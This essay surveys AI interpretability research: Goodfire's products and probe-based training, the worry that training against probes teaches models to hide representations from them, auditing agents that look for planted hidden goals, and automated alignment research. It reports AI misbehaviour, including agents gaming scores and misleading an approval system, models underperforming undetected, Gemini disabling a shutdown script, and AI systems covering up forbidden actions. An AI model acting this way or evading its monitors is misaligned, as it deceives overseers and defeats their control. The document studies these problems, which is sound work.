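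Goodfire, the startup where Nick Cammarata studies neurons, is trying to sell interpretability. Eric Ho, Daniel Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in 2024. Work-Bench, an investor, writes in *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability* that Ho and Balsam met at RippleMatch, a startup Ho had co-founded, and that McGrath had helped found Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

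In April 2025 Goodfire raised $50 million. Anthropic invested, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) that he considered this kind of research among the best bets for making AI understandable and steerable. But Anthropic reportedly put in only $1 million, so investors looking for a return supplied most of the money. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes two products, one for designing models and one for scientific discovery, and names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology laboratory, as partners.

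McGrath sets out the plan for designing models in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. At present, developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. He wants them to see what each example would teach the model and choose what it learns. His illustration is a text that solves maths problems in the voice of a pirate, from which a model would learn both maths and pirate talk. To separate the two, Goodfire takes the gradient *g* that training would use at each position in the text and scores each SAE feature by

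score = average of *a* × (*d* · *g*)

where *a* is the feature's activation and *d* its direction. At a position where *g* is (3, 2), an "arithmetic" feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 1 scores 3, and a "pirate" feature with direction (0, 1) and activation 2 scores 4.

Deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't stop the model from learning pirate talk, because training on the text still rewards it and the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath writes that other algorithms do make it possible to choose what the model learns, though so far mainly for fairly simple behaviours.

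### Results

Goodfire's best-documented result concerns hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, as follows:

1. Gemma answers a question at length. One probe finds the factual claims in its answer, and another estimates the chance that each is false.
2. When a claim looks false, Gemma decides in a separate conversation whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes the new wording.
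3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the new wording, and probes on the copy's activations score it.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The finished system hallucinated 58% less than the original model, but the trained model accounts for only 10 of those percentage points. Another 13 come from fixing individual claims. The remaining 35 come from inserting the corrections while Gemma is still writing, which seems to make it more careful afterwards. To get the full benefit, a customer therefore has to keep running the probes and have Gemma write 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim. With the probes and inserted corrections but no training, the original Gemma hallucinated about 30% less.

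The strongest selling point is the price. Scoring the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,818 in computing. Prasad and colleagues estimate that checking the claims with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. They still needed Gemini to label the probes' training examples, and they also used it to grade the results, so any consistent mistakes by Gemini could have affected both, though they also checked labels by hand. The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so it didn't improve just by saying less. But the probes missed 44% of the false claims.

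In November 2026 Goodfire announced a related method for discouraging cheating. Booth's TIME article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes an experiment in which models solved maths puzzles with access to a file of answers they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. Penalising them when a probe detected cheating reduced the rate to nearly zero. The researchers then gave the models chess problems. Models trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those trained with it.

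The change of task makes this more impressive than the maths result alone, but the models were about 1/300th the size of leading systems. Naomi Saphra, co-author of *Mechanistic?*, told TIME that the method could be a breakthrough, but that its usefulness would depend partly on how much human effort it takes to identify the internal patterns. The article discloses that TIME's owner is the chief executive of Salesforce, which has invested in Goodfire.

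The scientific results are harder to assess. Goodfire says it found a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) by studying a model that the company Prima Mente trained on epigenetic data, which records chemical changes that affect how genes work. The funding announcement calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model, but gives no figures for how well the biomarkers detect the disease. McGrath had earlier helped extract chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and teach them to a grandmaster.

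### Training on interpretability signals

Some safety researchers think Goodfire's main product could ruin the tools it depends on. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on LessWrong, warns that optimising a model against an interpretability technique eventually degrades the technique. Suppose a probe detects cheating from the first of two numbers in an activation. Training could lower that number from 3 to 0 either by stopping the cheating or by moving the representation of cheating to the second number. In the second case, the probe would report no cheating even though the model still cheats. One commenter adds that choosing among parts of the gradient doesn't solve this, because the optimisation pressure moves into the parts that nobody understands.

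In its hallucination experiment, Goodfire ran the probes on a frozen copy of Gemma, so the model being trained could raise its reward only by changing its words, not by rearranging its own activations. After training, the probes ranked corrections as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change this.

The safeguard is limited because the frozen copy's activations depend only on the text, which matters more for safety than for hallucinations. If two models write the same sentence, one honestly and the other as part of a hidden plan, the copy's activations are identical and both models get the same reward. A developer who wants to penalise the hidden plan has to read the activations of the model being trained, which brings back the original problem. TIME's account suggests that the November method runs this risk,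 because penalising an internal pattern can make a probe unable to detect it. Thomas Fel, a co-author of the paper, says that recalibrating the probe could make patterns detectable again, and that more sophisticated tools could find some that simple probes missed.

McGrath proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as SAEs, while a developer can use slow and thorough ones, such as activation oracles, for a single inspection before release. He acknowledges that the tools may rely on shared assumptions about how networks represent things, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others. He also acknowledges that nobody has tested his solution properly.

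*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, another LessWrong post, defends the research. All training rewards an imperfect measure of what developers want, and models usually learn whichever solution is easiest. A probe therefore only has to be harder to evade than the good behaviour is to learn. According to the post, a greater risk is retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, which could teach a model to avoid any representation that a probe can read. Fel's recalibration is a reassuring check after training, but it would be dangerous to do it routinely during training.

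Critics in the comments worry less about the experiments than about companies adopting a profitable method before anyone has shown that the checks still work. Their worry seems right, especially when the seller would also be the one checking for damage. The post says someone else could easily do this research, so a safety funder could pay for it without waiting for Goodfire.

### What customers will pay for

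Debugging has an obvious market. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively, although expert testers had noticed beforehand that it felt "off". Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that better tools might have let OpenAI find out why before release. Potts cites the same episode against the field, because as far as the public knows OpenAI found and fixed the problem without examining any circuits or activations. Both can be right, since companies want such faults fixed but an interpretability tool has to compete with reading the outputs and retraining. One such tool proved useful when Anthropic used it to trace Claude's Russian replies to faulty training data.

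Tools for controlling model behaviour should sell for similar reasons, and the 90-fold saving on rewards would appeal to any developer if it holds up. Hospitals and drug companies could become customers for scientific discovery, though they have no reason to care whether a chatbot is deceptive. Their money would support the same staff and general methods, but a tool that finds disease markers in a biological model may not help detect lies in a language model.

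The market for tools that detect concealed aims in AI looked weak until OpenAI had an emergency. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of the report, says that a senior OpenAI executive suggested either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or some other commercial deal. Goodfire was not sold, and its managers thought it might be worth more in the long run as an independent company with several developers as customers.

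Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata had re-examined the image-classifier neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and he now thinks it detects a V shape found in both. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a much newer language model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work meaningful but warns against comparing the 90% figure directly with the 1.7% from 2023. Potts, in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), dismisses the argument as little more than a hunch. If Cammarata is right, interpretability will get cheaper, but customers will also find it easier to do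 without Goodfire.

OpenAI's interest is evidence that a developer may pay a lot for interpretability for safety reasons. But that interest came after the breaches, and an executive's suggested price is much weaker evidence than a completed sale.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce to work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Goodfire will use its platform to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work. The work can still be useful, since OpenAI's researchers are the people who can fix a bad training run, but it isn't an independent audit.

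Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

Even so, OpenAI decides what the assessors may see. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A company will pay to find faults it can repair privately, but an auditor's most valuable finding may be one that delays a profitable release. An auditor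 that also hopes to sell software to the company has a reason to avoid such findings, so someone other than the company would have to pay for audits that look for them.

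## AI systems that do interpretability research

Capabilities research may also lead to interpretability tools indirectly, by producing AI systems that can do interpretability research. Language models already label features and run experiments on other models. If they keep getting better at this, a funder who waits could buy the same research for much less.

### Labels for neurons and features

Safety researchers at OpenAI tried this as soon as they had a capable enough model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL. The procedure, which The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* outlines, has three steps:

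1. GPT-4 reads texts that activate a neuron, along with the activation at each word, and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 reads only the explanation and predicts the neuron's activation at each word of a text.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is worthless. Suppose the explanation is "legal terms" and the text is "The judge walked to the court". The predictions might be 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 8. If the neuron responds only to people with legal jobs, its activations might be 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.73, a good score even though the explanation wrongly predicts that the neuron responds to "court".

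OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did. But more capable models wrote better explanations on average, and OpenAI hoped to automate alignment research with a method that would improve as AI did.

A high score also doesn't show what a neuron is for. OpenAI noted that a neuron that responds to full stops could be preparing for a capital letter or counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, tested whether neurons responded to all and only the texts that fitted GPT-4's explanations, and whether changing a neuron had the effect its explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of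 the implied effect.

SAE researchers adopted the method anyway because they had no practical alternative. At one minute per feature, one person would need about 280 working years to label the 34 million features of Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. Later work found that SAEs trained on random networks score about as well as SAEs trained on real models, which cast doubt on both the scores and the SAEs.

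Letting the model run experiments before it settles on a label can improve the labels. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps. The agent proposes competing explanations and writes prompts to tell them apart. Its explanations were better than those a model wrote in one attempt.

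### Agents that explain circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each component did in six circuits that people had already analysed. In each round, the agent wrote three to five hypotheses and chose experiments, such as activation patching or the logit lens. It made about 14 tool calls per component.

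The agent's explanations came fairly close to the published ones, but Claude did about as well when given a fixed set of experimental results in a single request. The agent also exposed a likely error by earlier researchers, who had described one attention head as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

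Unfortunately, Claude already knew some of the answers. One of the six tasks used the best-known circuit in the field, which completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude could list this circuit's attention heads and their roles from memory, though it never mentioned this during the analysis. To find out whether it was using the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed noise into the results:

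shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy fell substantially once α went above 0.7, so Claude wasn't relying on memory alone. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the problem by using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. One of these computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so for "c, x, a" it gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. One component detects each "x" and another averages the detections. A language model agent is given some inputs and outputs and a list of the network's components. For each component, it makes observations, proposes a role and tests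 that hypothesis by intervening on the network, trying up to three hypotheses. It then assigns the component to one of five categories and describes the task the whole network performs.

| Model running the agent | Components in the right category | Tasks described correctly | Code that ran without errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
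| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

These figures slightly overstate the agents' ability. Always guessing the most common category would be right 44% of the time, and an agent can sometimes infer the task from the examples without looking inside the network. Claude Code, a general programming agent, did this in 4 of 31 cases when Khan and colleagues let it choose its own approach. In another 12 cases, it made observations but never intervened to test its explanation.

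The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed more often when testing those hypotheses, either because the experiment didn't test the whole claim or because the code crashed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only about half its code ran.

The ranking changed on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary model. Claude described 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly and GPT-5.4 described 6. Gemini, which had been best at describing the artificial tasks, got 1 right and 7 wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. This is one circuit, so the result could be bad luck, but it suggests that success on small artificial networks may not carry over to real ones.

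Both studies used models from capabilities research. The US National Science Foundation and the Foresight Institute funded Khan's group. Haklay's group received Israeli, European and American public funding, and Coefficient Giving funded four of its members.

### Agents that audit models

Auditing is closer to what a safety team needs, because the agent must find a problem without knowing which part of the model to examine. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that its auditing agents had uncovered hidden goals in tests. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a broader test with 56 models. Researchers trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess when asked.

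The investigating agent did best with tools that used other language models to write varied prompts for the target. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but not as much. Barez and colleagues also report that activation oracles gave interpretability agents no clear gains. Anthropic's trial of natural language autoencoders had better results, but it involved only one model with a hidden goal.

These results suggest that agents won't make an interpretability tool useful just by using it more patiently than people would. They don't show that examining a model's internals is useless, because the behaviours in *AuditBench* appear in the models' answers if the agent finds the right prompt, whereas a model that recognised the audit might behave well throughout.

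### Ten alignment failures and two rejected papers

Agents have done much better at safety research when each attempt gets a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and get a score. It could also read the other agents' results.

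For each benchmark, the score measures how much of the gap to perfect performance the training closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.9 closes 80% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so neglecting any one benchmark sharply lowers the combined score. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a combined score of 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%.

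The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring). They reduced all ten failures on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and they also worked on larger models.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky.

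Almost none of this is interpretability, because the agents changed how models were trained and observed the results. The main exception is that their methods against jailbreaks included editing the direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. Andy Arditi and colleagues had described that direction in 2024, so the agents were using an interpretability result that people had produced. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reports that agents outperformed human researchers, but the task was again a training problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

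In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that were closer to interpretability. One was whether researchers can break a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control them by editing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate, given full access to its activations. Both came from papers that weren't yet public. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for language model calls, and access to graphics processors. The papers' own authors graded the results.

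The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. On the second question, the agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and never changed course again. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Automated reviewers had also criticised the drafts, but the agents mostly added caveats in response. They finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

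The study's sample was only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Repeating the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results, though newer models may do better. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on endless errors, so even people who study these systems underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

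Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in models can't be why one succeeded and the other failed. Chen's agents got a reliable score after each half-hour of training, while Kirgis's had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

### Is it better to wait for cheap AI labour?

Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting graphics processors, and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. If agents could do interpretability research as well as people, the same money would buy about 37 times as many hours of work. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of experimental work, including on transparency. On this view, paying a team for two years is a waste if agents will soon be able to do the same work in a month.

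The argument is strong for work that is easy to check, such as labelling features, writing software libraries and running routine patching experiments. It is weaker for research where nobody has defined success. It also assumes that someone will choose to use the cheap labour for interpretability.

A company can use the same agents to inspect its next model or to make that model more capable, and the second use brings in more money. In Chen's experiment, starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve the results. People contributed the benchmarks and the choice of failures. Outsiders who want to make different choices may not have access to the best models. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

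Interpretability has few metrics worth optimising. If agents had taken over the DeepMind team's work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024, they would have improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error much faster, but learned no more about whether SAEs were useful. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which had agents design models that other AI systems could interpret easily, reports that some agents gamed the interpretability test.

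Better tests are possible. Khan's circuits and the models in *AuditBench* have known answers, although Khan's circuits average only two components each. Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no known answer, based on the idea that if two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. For most of the circuits they tried, groupings of heads that did well on this test also tended to match human experts' groupings, but for one circuit the two were almost unrelated. People can improve such tests now, and they will be more useful when thousands of agents can use them.

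The hardest problem with waiting for AI systems to do interpretability research is that those systems need checking too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimising for reviewers' approval leaves the mistakes they are least likely to catch. If a draft has ten errors and reviewers can spot nine, an agent that revises until they approve will leave only the tenth. Copies of one model may also share blind spots. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of errors, only one error in 1,000 will get past all three, but three copies of a model might all miss the same 10%.

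Some errors may be deliberate. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that models could underperform on purpose in machine-learning research without simple monitors detecting it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that approved proposals. The monitor that caught the cheating read the agents' written reasoning, where some agents openly described what they were doing. It would probably catch less in a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is shorter and easier for the model to control.

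A funder who waits for AI agents to build the replacement for written reasoning may have to trust those agents before the replacement exists. People can partly avoid this circularity by testing the agents' tool on models in which people have planted hidden behaviours. But they have to prepare those models before the agents start work, and the agents must not have seen the answers.

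## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Anyone who expects AI agents, companies or academics to supply the next interpretability tool relies on a view of how people built the earlier ones. A simple view is that the ideas came from other sciences, the ingredients came from capabilities research, and safety teams validated the tools and put them to use. The table below gives the main source at each stage of the eight cases. The main source is whoever did most of the work, even if someone else did it first. The table classifies work by its purpose rather than the researchers' employer, with "safety" short for dedicated safety work and "capabilities" for capabilities research.

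| Case | Idea | Adaptation to modern models | Validation and scaling | Use on a deployed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures of what image classifiers respond to | Other science (explaining classifiers) | Capabilities (ImageNet contests) | Other science (random-weights test) | Other science (medical imaging) |
| Linear probes and steering vectors | Other science (diagnosing classifiers) | Other science (linguistics) | Other science (control tasks) | Safety (monitors for Claude and Gemini) |
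| Sparse autoencoders | Other science (neuroscience) | Safety (small language models) | Safety (Claude, GPT-4 and Gemma) | Safety (audits of Claude) |
| Attribution graphs | Other science (causal mediation) | Safety (transcoders) | Safety (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Safety (audit of Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Descriptions of activations in words | Other science (a blogger's logit lens) | Safety (activation oracles) | Safety (secret-word tests) | Safety (audits of Claude) |
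| Written chains of thought | Capabilities (prompting) | Capabilities (reasoning models) | Safety (tests with hints) | Safety (monitoring at OpenAI) |
| Companies that sell interpretability | Other science (linear probes) | Capabilities (cheaper training rewards) | Capabilities (Goodfire's own tests) | Too early (OpenAI agreement, November 2026) |
| AI systems that do interpretability research | Safety (GPT-4's labels for neurons) | Safety (auditing agents) | Other science (circuits with known answers) | Safety (labels for Claude's features) |

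The simple view is right about ideas. Other science is the main source of ideas in six rows, although linear probes account for two of those rows. The exceptions are written chains of thought and AI systems that do interpretability research. Both would have been of little use before language models could write well.

The table has no column for ingredients because supplying them isn't a stage. Capabilities research provided the models in every row, as expected, because there would be little to interpret without capable models. The adaptation column is more informative, because capabilities researchers did most of that work in only three rows. Each time they had a direct reason to do it: a better classifier, higher test scores or more efficient training.

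Safety teams did most of the validation and scaling in four rows, so the simple view is only half right there. Academics devised the best-known checks on saliency maps and probes, and did much of the testing of interpretability agents. Written reasoning fits the simple view better. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research edited a model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed the model's remarks about being tested, and rarer when they added such remarks. This is a useful check on whether the text affects what the model does, and a team that only wanted higher scores would have had little reason to run it.

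Safety teams are the main users, appearing in six of the seven rows that have an entry for use. This is partly because companies describe audits in their safety reports but usually don't report their engineers' own debugging.

Some of the cells could reasonably be filled in differently. Steering grew out of word arithmetic, which is capabilities research. Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionaries to BERT before safety researchers took them up, and safety teams did most of the work to make probes reliable enough for Gemini. Even if all three cells were changed, most of the ideas would still come from other science, and safety teams would still account for most of the use. A bigger weakness is that the rows aren't independent. Chris Olah's team at Anthropic did much of the work on sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, and his colleagues later developed the Jacobian lens, so these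 rows partly record the history of one research programme.

### Two communities studying the same models

The wider field's history helps explain why the sources change from one column to the next. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency maps, which researchers were beginning to distrust. His approach was new to people who studied image models. But when his group turned to language in 2021, academics there were already probing layers, studying single neurons and intervening on them.

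The label "mechanistic" came to indicate who had done the work more than how. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic but did not give that label to the paper he credited with inventing it. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves sort papers by the lead authors' backgrounds. They write that if people worried about AI risk lost interest in the subject, many researchers might leave and some generous funding might disappear, but they expect others to continue as long as there are models nobody understands.

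*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence of how large that remaining supply might be. It traces citations to and from papers at the two leading conferences on language processing between 2018 and 2023, covering 185,384 papers in all. The conferences published 90 papers on interpretability and analysis in 2020, before most safety researchers had turned to language models, and 160 in 2023. No other subject with its own track throughout that period grew as fast.

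Most citations to interpretability papers came from work on other subjects. To compare citations across subjects without letting a few famous papers distort the result, Mosbach and colleagues calculated how often a random paper on one subject has more citations than a random paper on another from the same year. An interpretability paper from 2023 had more citations than one on machine translation 57.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

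The influence on leading models is weaker. Of the 50 most cited papers on other subjects, 22 drew heavily on an interpretability paper and 28 did not. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that such work acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them. They also surveyed 138 people in the field, most of whom thought that progress since 2019 would have been slower but not impossible without interpretability. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than others did. Of five research areas, respondents thought interpretability mattered least to engineering large language models, where 31% called it unimportant.

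These figures don't show how much credit academics and safety teams each deserve. The study counts any paper about how models behave, including many that don't examine a model's internals, and it leaves out the forums and company websites where safety researchers published much of their work. A program classified most of the papers by subject, and on two sets of papers with known subjects it identified interpretability correctly 78% and 88% of the time. PhD students made up 41% of the survey's respondents. Still, academics were producing plenty of analysis before safety researchers joined them, and most of the people who built the best-known models didn't depend on that analysis. This matches the adaptation column, where capabilities researchers did the work only when it helped them directly.

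Several respondents objected to being asked about usefulness. "It's cool! That's enough for me," one wrote. People can have this motive without wanting to build a product or fearing a catastrophe, and it probably accounts for much of the other science in the table.

### How many people do this work

The people who build interpretability tools are hard to count because many do it part-time or call the work something else. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers use simple tools such as probes and steering to solve specific safety problems. The estimate excludes work aimed at complete reverse engineering. The 160 conference papers from 2023 probably involved several times as many people, few of them working on interpretability full-time.

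Author lists give a rough idea of who employs the researchers that safety-minded people regard as experts. Of the first 25 authors listed on Sharkey and colleagues' review of open problems, 7 were at universities, 5 at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and 13 at nonprofits, startups and other small organisations. Six of those 13 worked for Apollo Research, which organised the review, so this isn't a fair sample.

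Neither figure measures influence well, because only people with a company's permission can look inside a model like Claude. Money also went disproportionately to a few methods. Astral Codex Ten reports that tens of millions of dollars came into the field after the first successes with sparse autoencoders in 2023.

### The charge of reinvention

Stephen Casper, who works on AI safety at MIT, shared academics' complaint that safety researchers were rediscovering old methods, and he argued the point in detail in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023). He had heard people in the safety community advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature, and he thought the effects were visible in the community's research.

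Casper's most detailed example is superposition. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues were studying "entangled" representations in 2012, and in 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used the words "polysemous" and "superposition" for word vectors with several meanings. Olah and colleagues described neurons with unrelated meanings in 2017 and 2020, but hardly discussed the earlier research. In 2022 Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to interpret with softmax linear units, a design in which the neurons in a layer compete. Casper points out that Krizhevsky's 2012 image classifier also made neurons compete.

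He makes a similar complaint about contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method for predicting from a model's activations when it will say something false. He considers it a kind of probe and thinks the paper should have discussed earlier work on probes. He also compares explaining a circuit with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, a mature field that has struggled with large problems for decades.

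Some people who replied agreed and added examples. One suggested that causal scrubbing, a safety group's method for testing explanations of circuits, might duplicate academic work on causal abstraction. Others thought Casper had gone too far. One wrote that a possible connection between circuits and program synthesis doesn't make circuits research a reinvention, and that scientists have often solved toy problems before real ones. Another argued that restating an old problem in new terms can be valuable. Casper also claimed that detecting deception is nearly the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are behaviours that someone plants in a model to appear on a particular cue. One objection was that a deceptive model need not change its behaviour so sharply, and that whether it counts as deceptive depends partly on its reasoning.

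Casper accepts that Olah's group seems to have known about the work on entanglement and discussed it more thoroughly in 2022. The dates he gives are still good evidence that many ideas didn't originate with safety researchers, but much weaker evidence that these researchers added nothing. As with Yun and colleagues' work on BERT, publishing the idea wasn't enough to produce dictionaries for large commercial models. Those came only from people who had a reason to build them and the means.

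### What safety teams now choose to build

Two of the teams that had the means have since changed their plans. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Smith, Nanda and six colleagues now typically start a project with a problem that matters for safety, then choose a proxy task they can measure on today's models to get evidence of progress on that problem. A bad proxy can mislead them. For example, a lie detector that only recognises a model writing "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a benchmark made up of such cases but miss a model that lies more subtly.

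The team also prefers the simplest method that works, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it finished a series of maths problems. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told not to resist. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

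The team still calls better methods a high priority, but wants researchers to show first that standard methods fail on a worthwhile task. For more open-ended work, the team aims to find out within about two weeks whether an approach is promising.

One critic replied that nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's work this way, because the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for using them. The DeepMind researchers concede that undirected science may produce the largest successes, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. But they think most interpretability researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. The table partly supports the critic, since no proxy task for AI safety would have led Olshausen and Field to study the visual cortex. It also suggests that safety teams don't have to do all the undirected work themselves, as long as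 they read what other people publish.

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that his team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to break models into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written output and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models generalise. The team made the change partly because there are now real incidents to investigate, in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators may not be able to work out why a model acted as it did from its outputs alone.

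So far these changes haven't reduced the number of new tools. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a copy of the Anthropic team's publication feed, lists activation oracles in December 2025 and HeadVis, a program for inspecting attention heads, in May 2026. Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens also appeared in 2026. Researchers have also continued to work on older tools. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether steering with that feature will change the model's behaviour. In the June edition, research fellows describe a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

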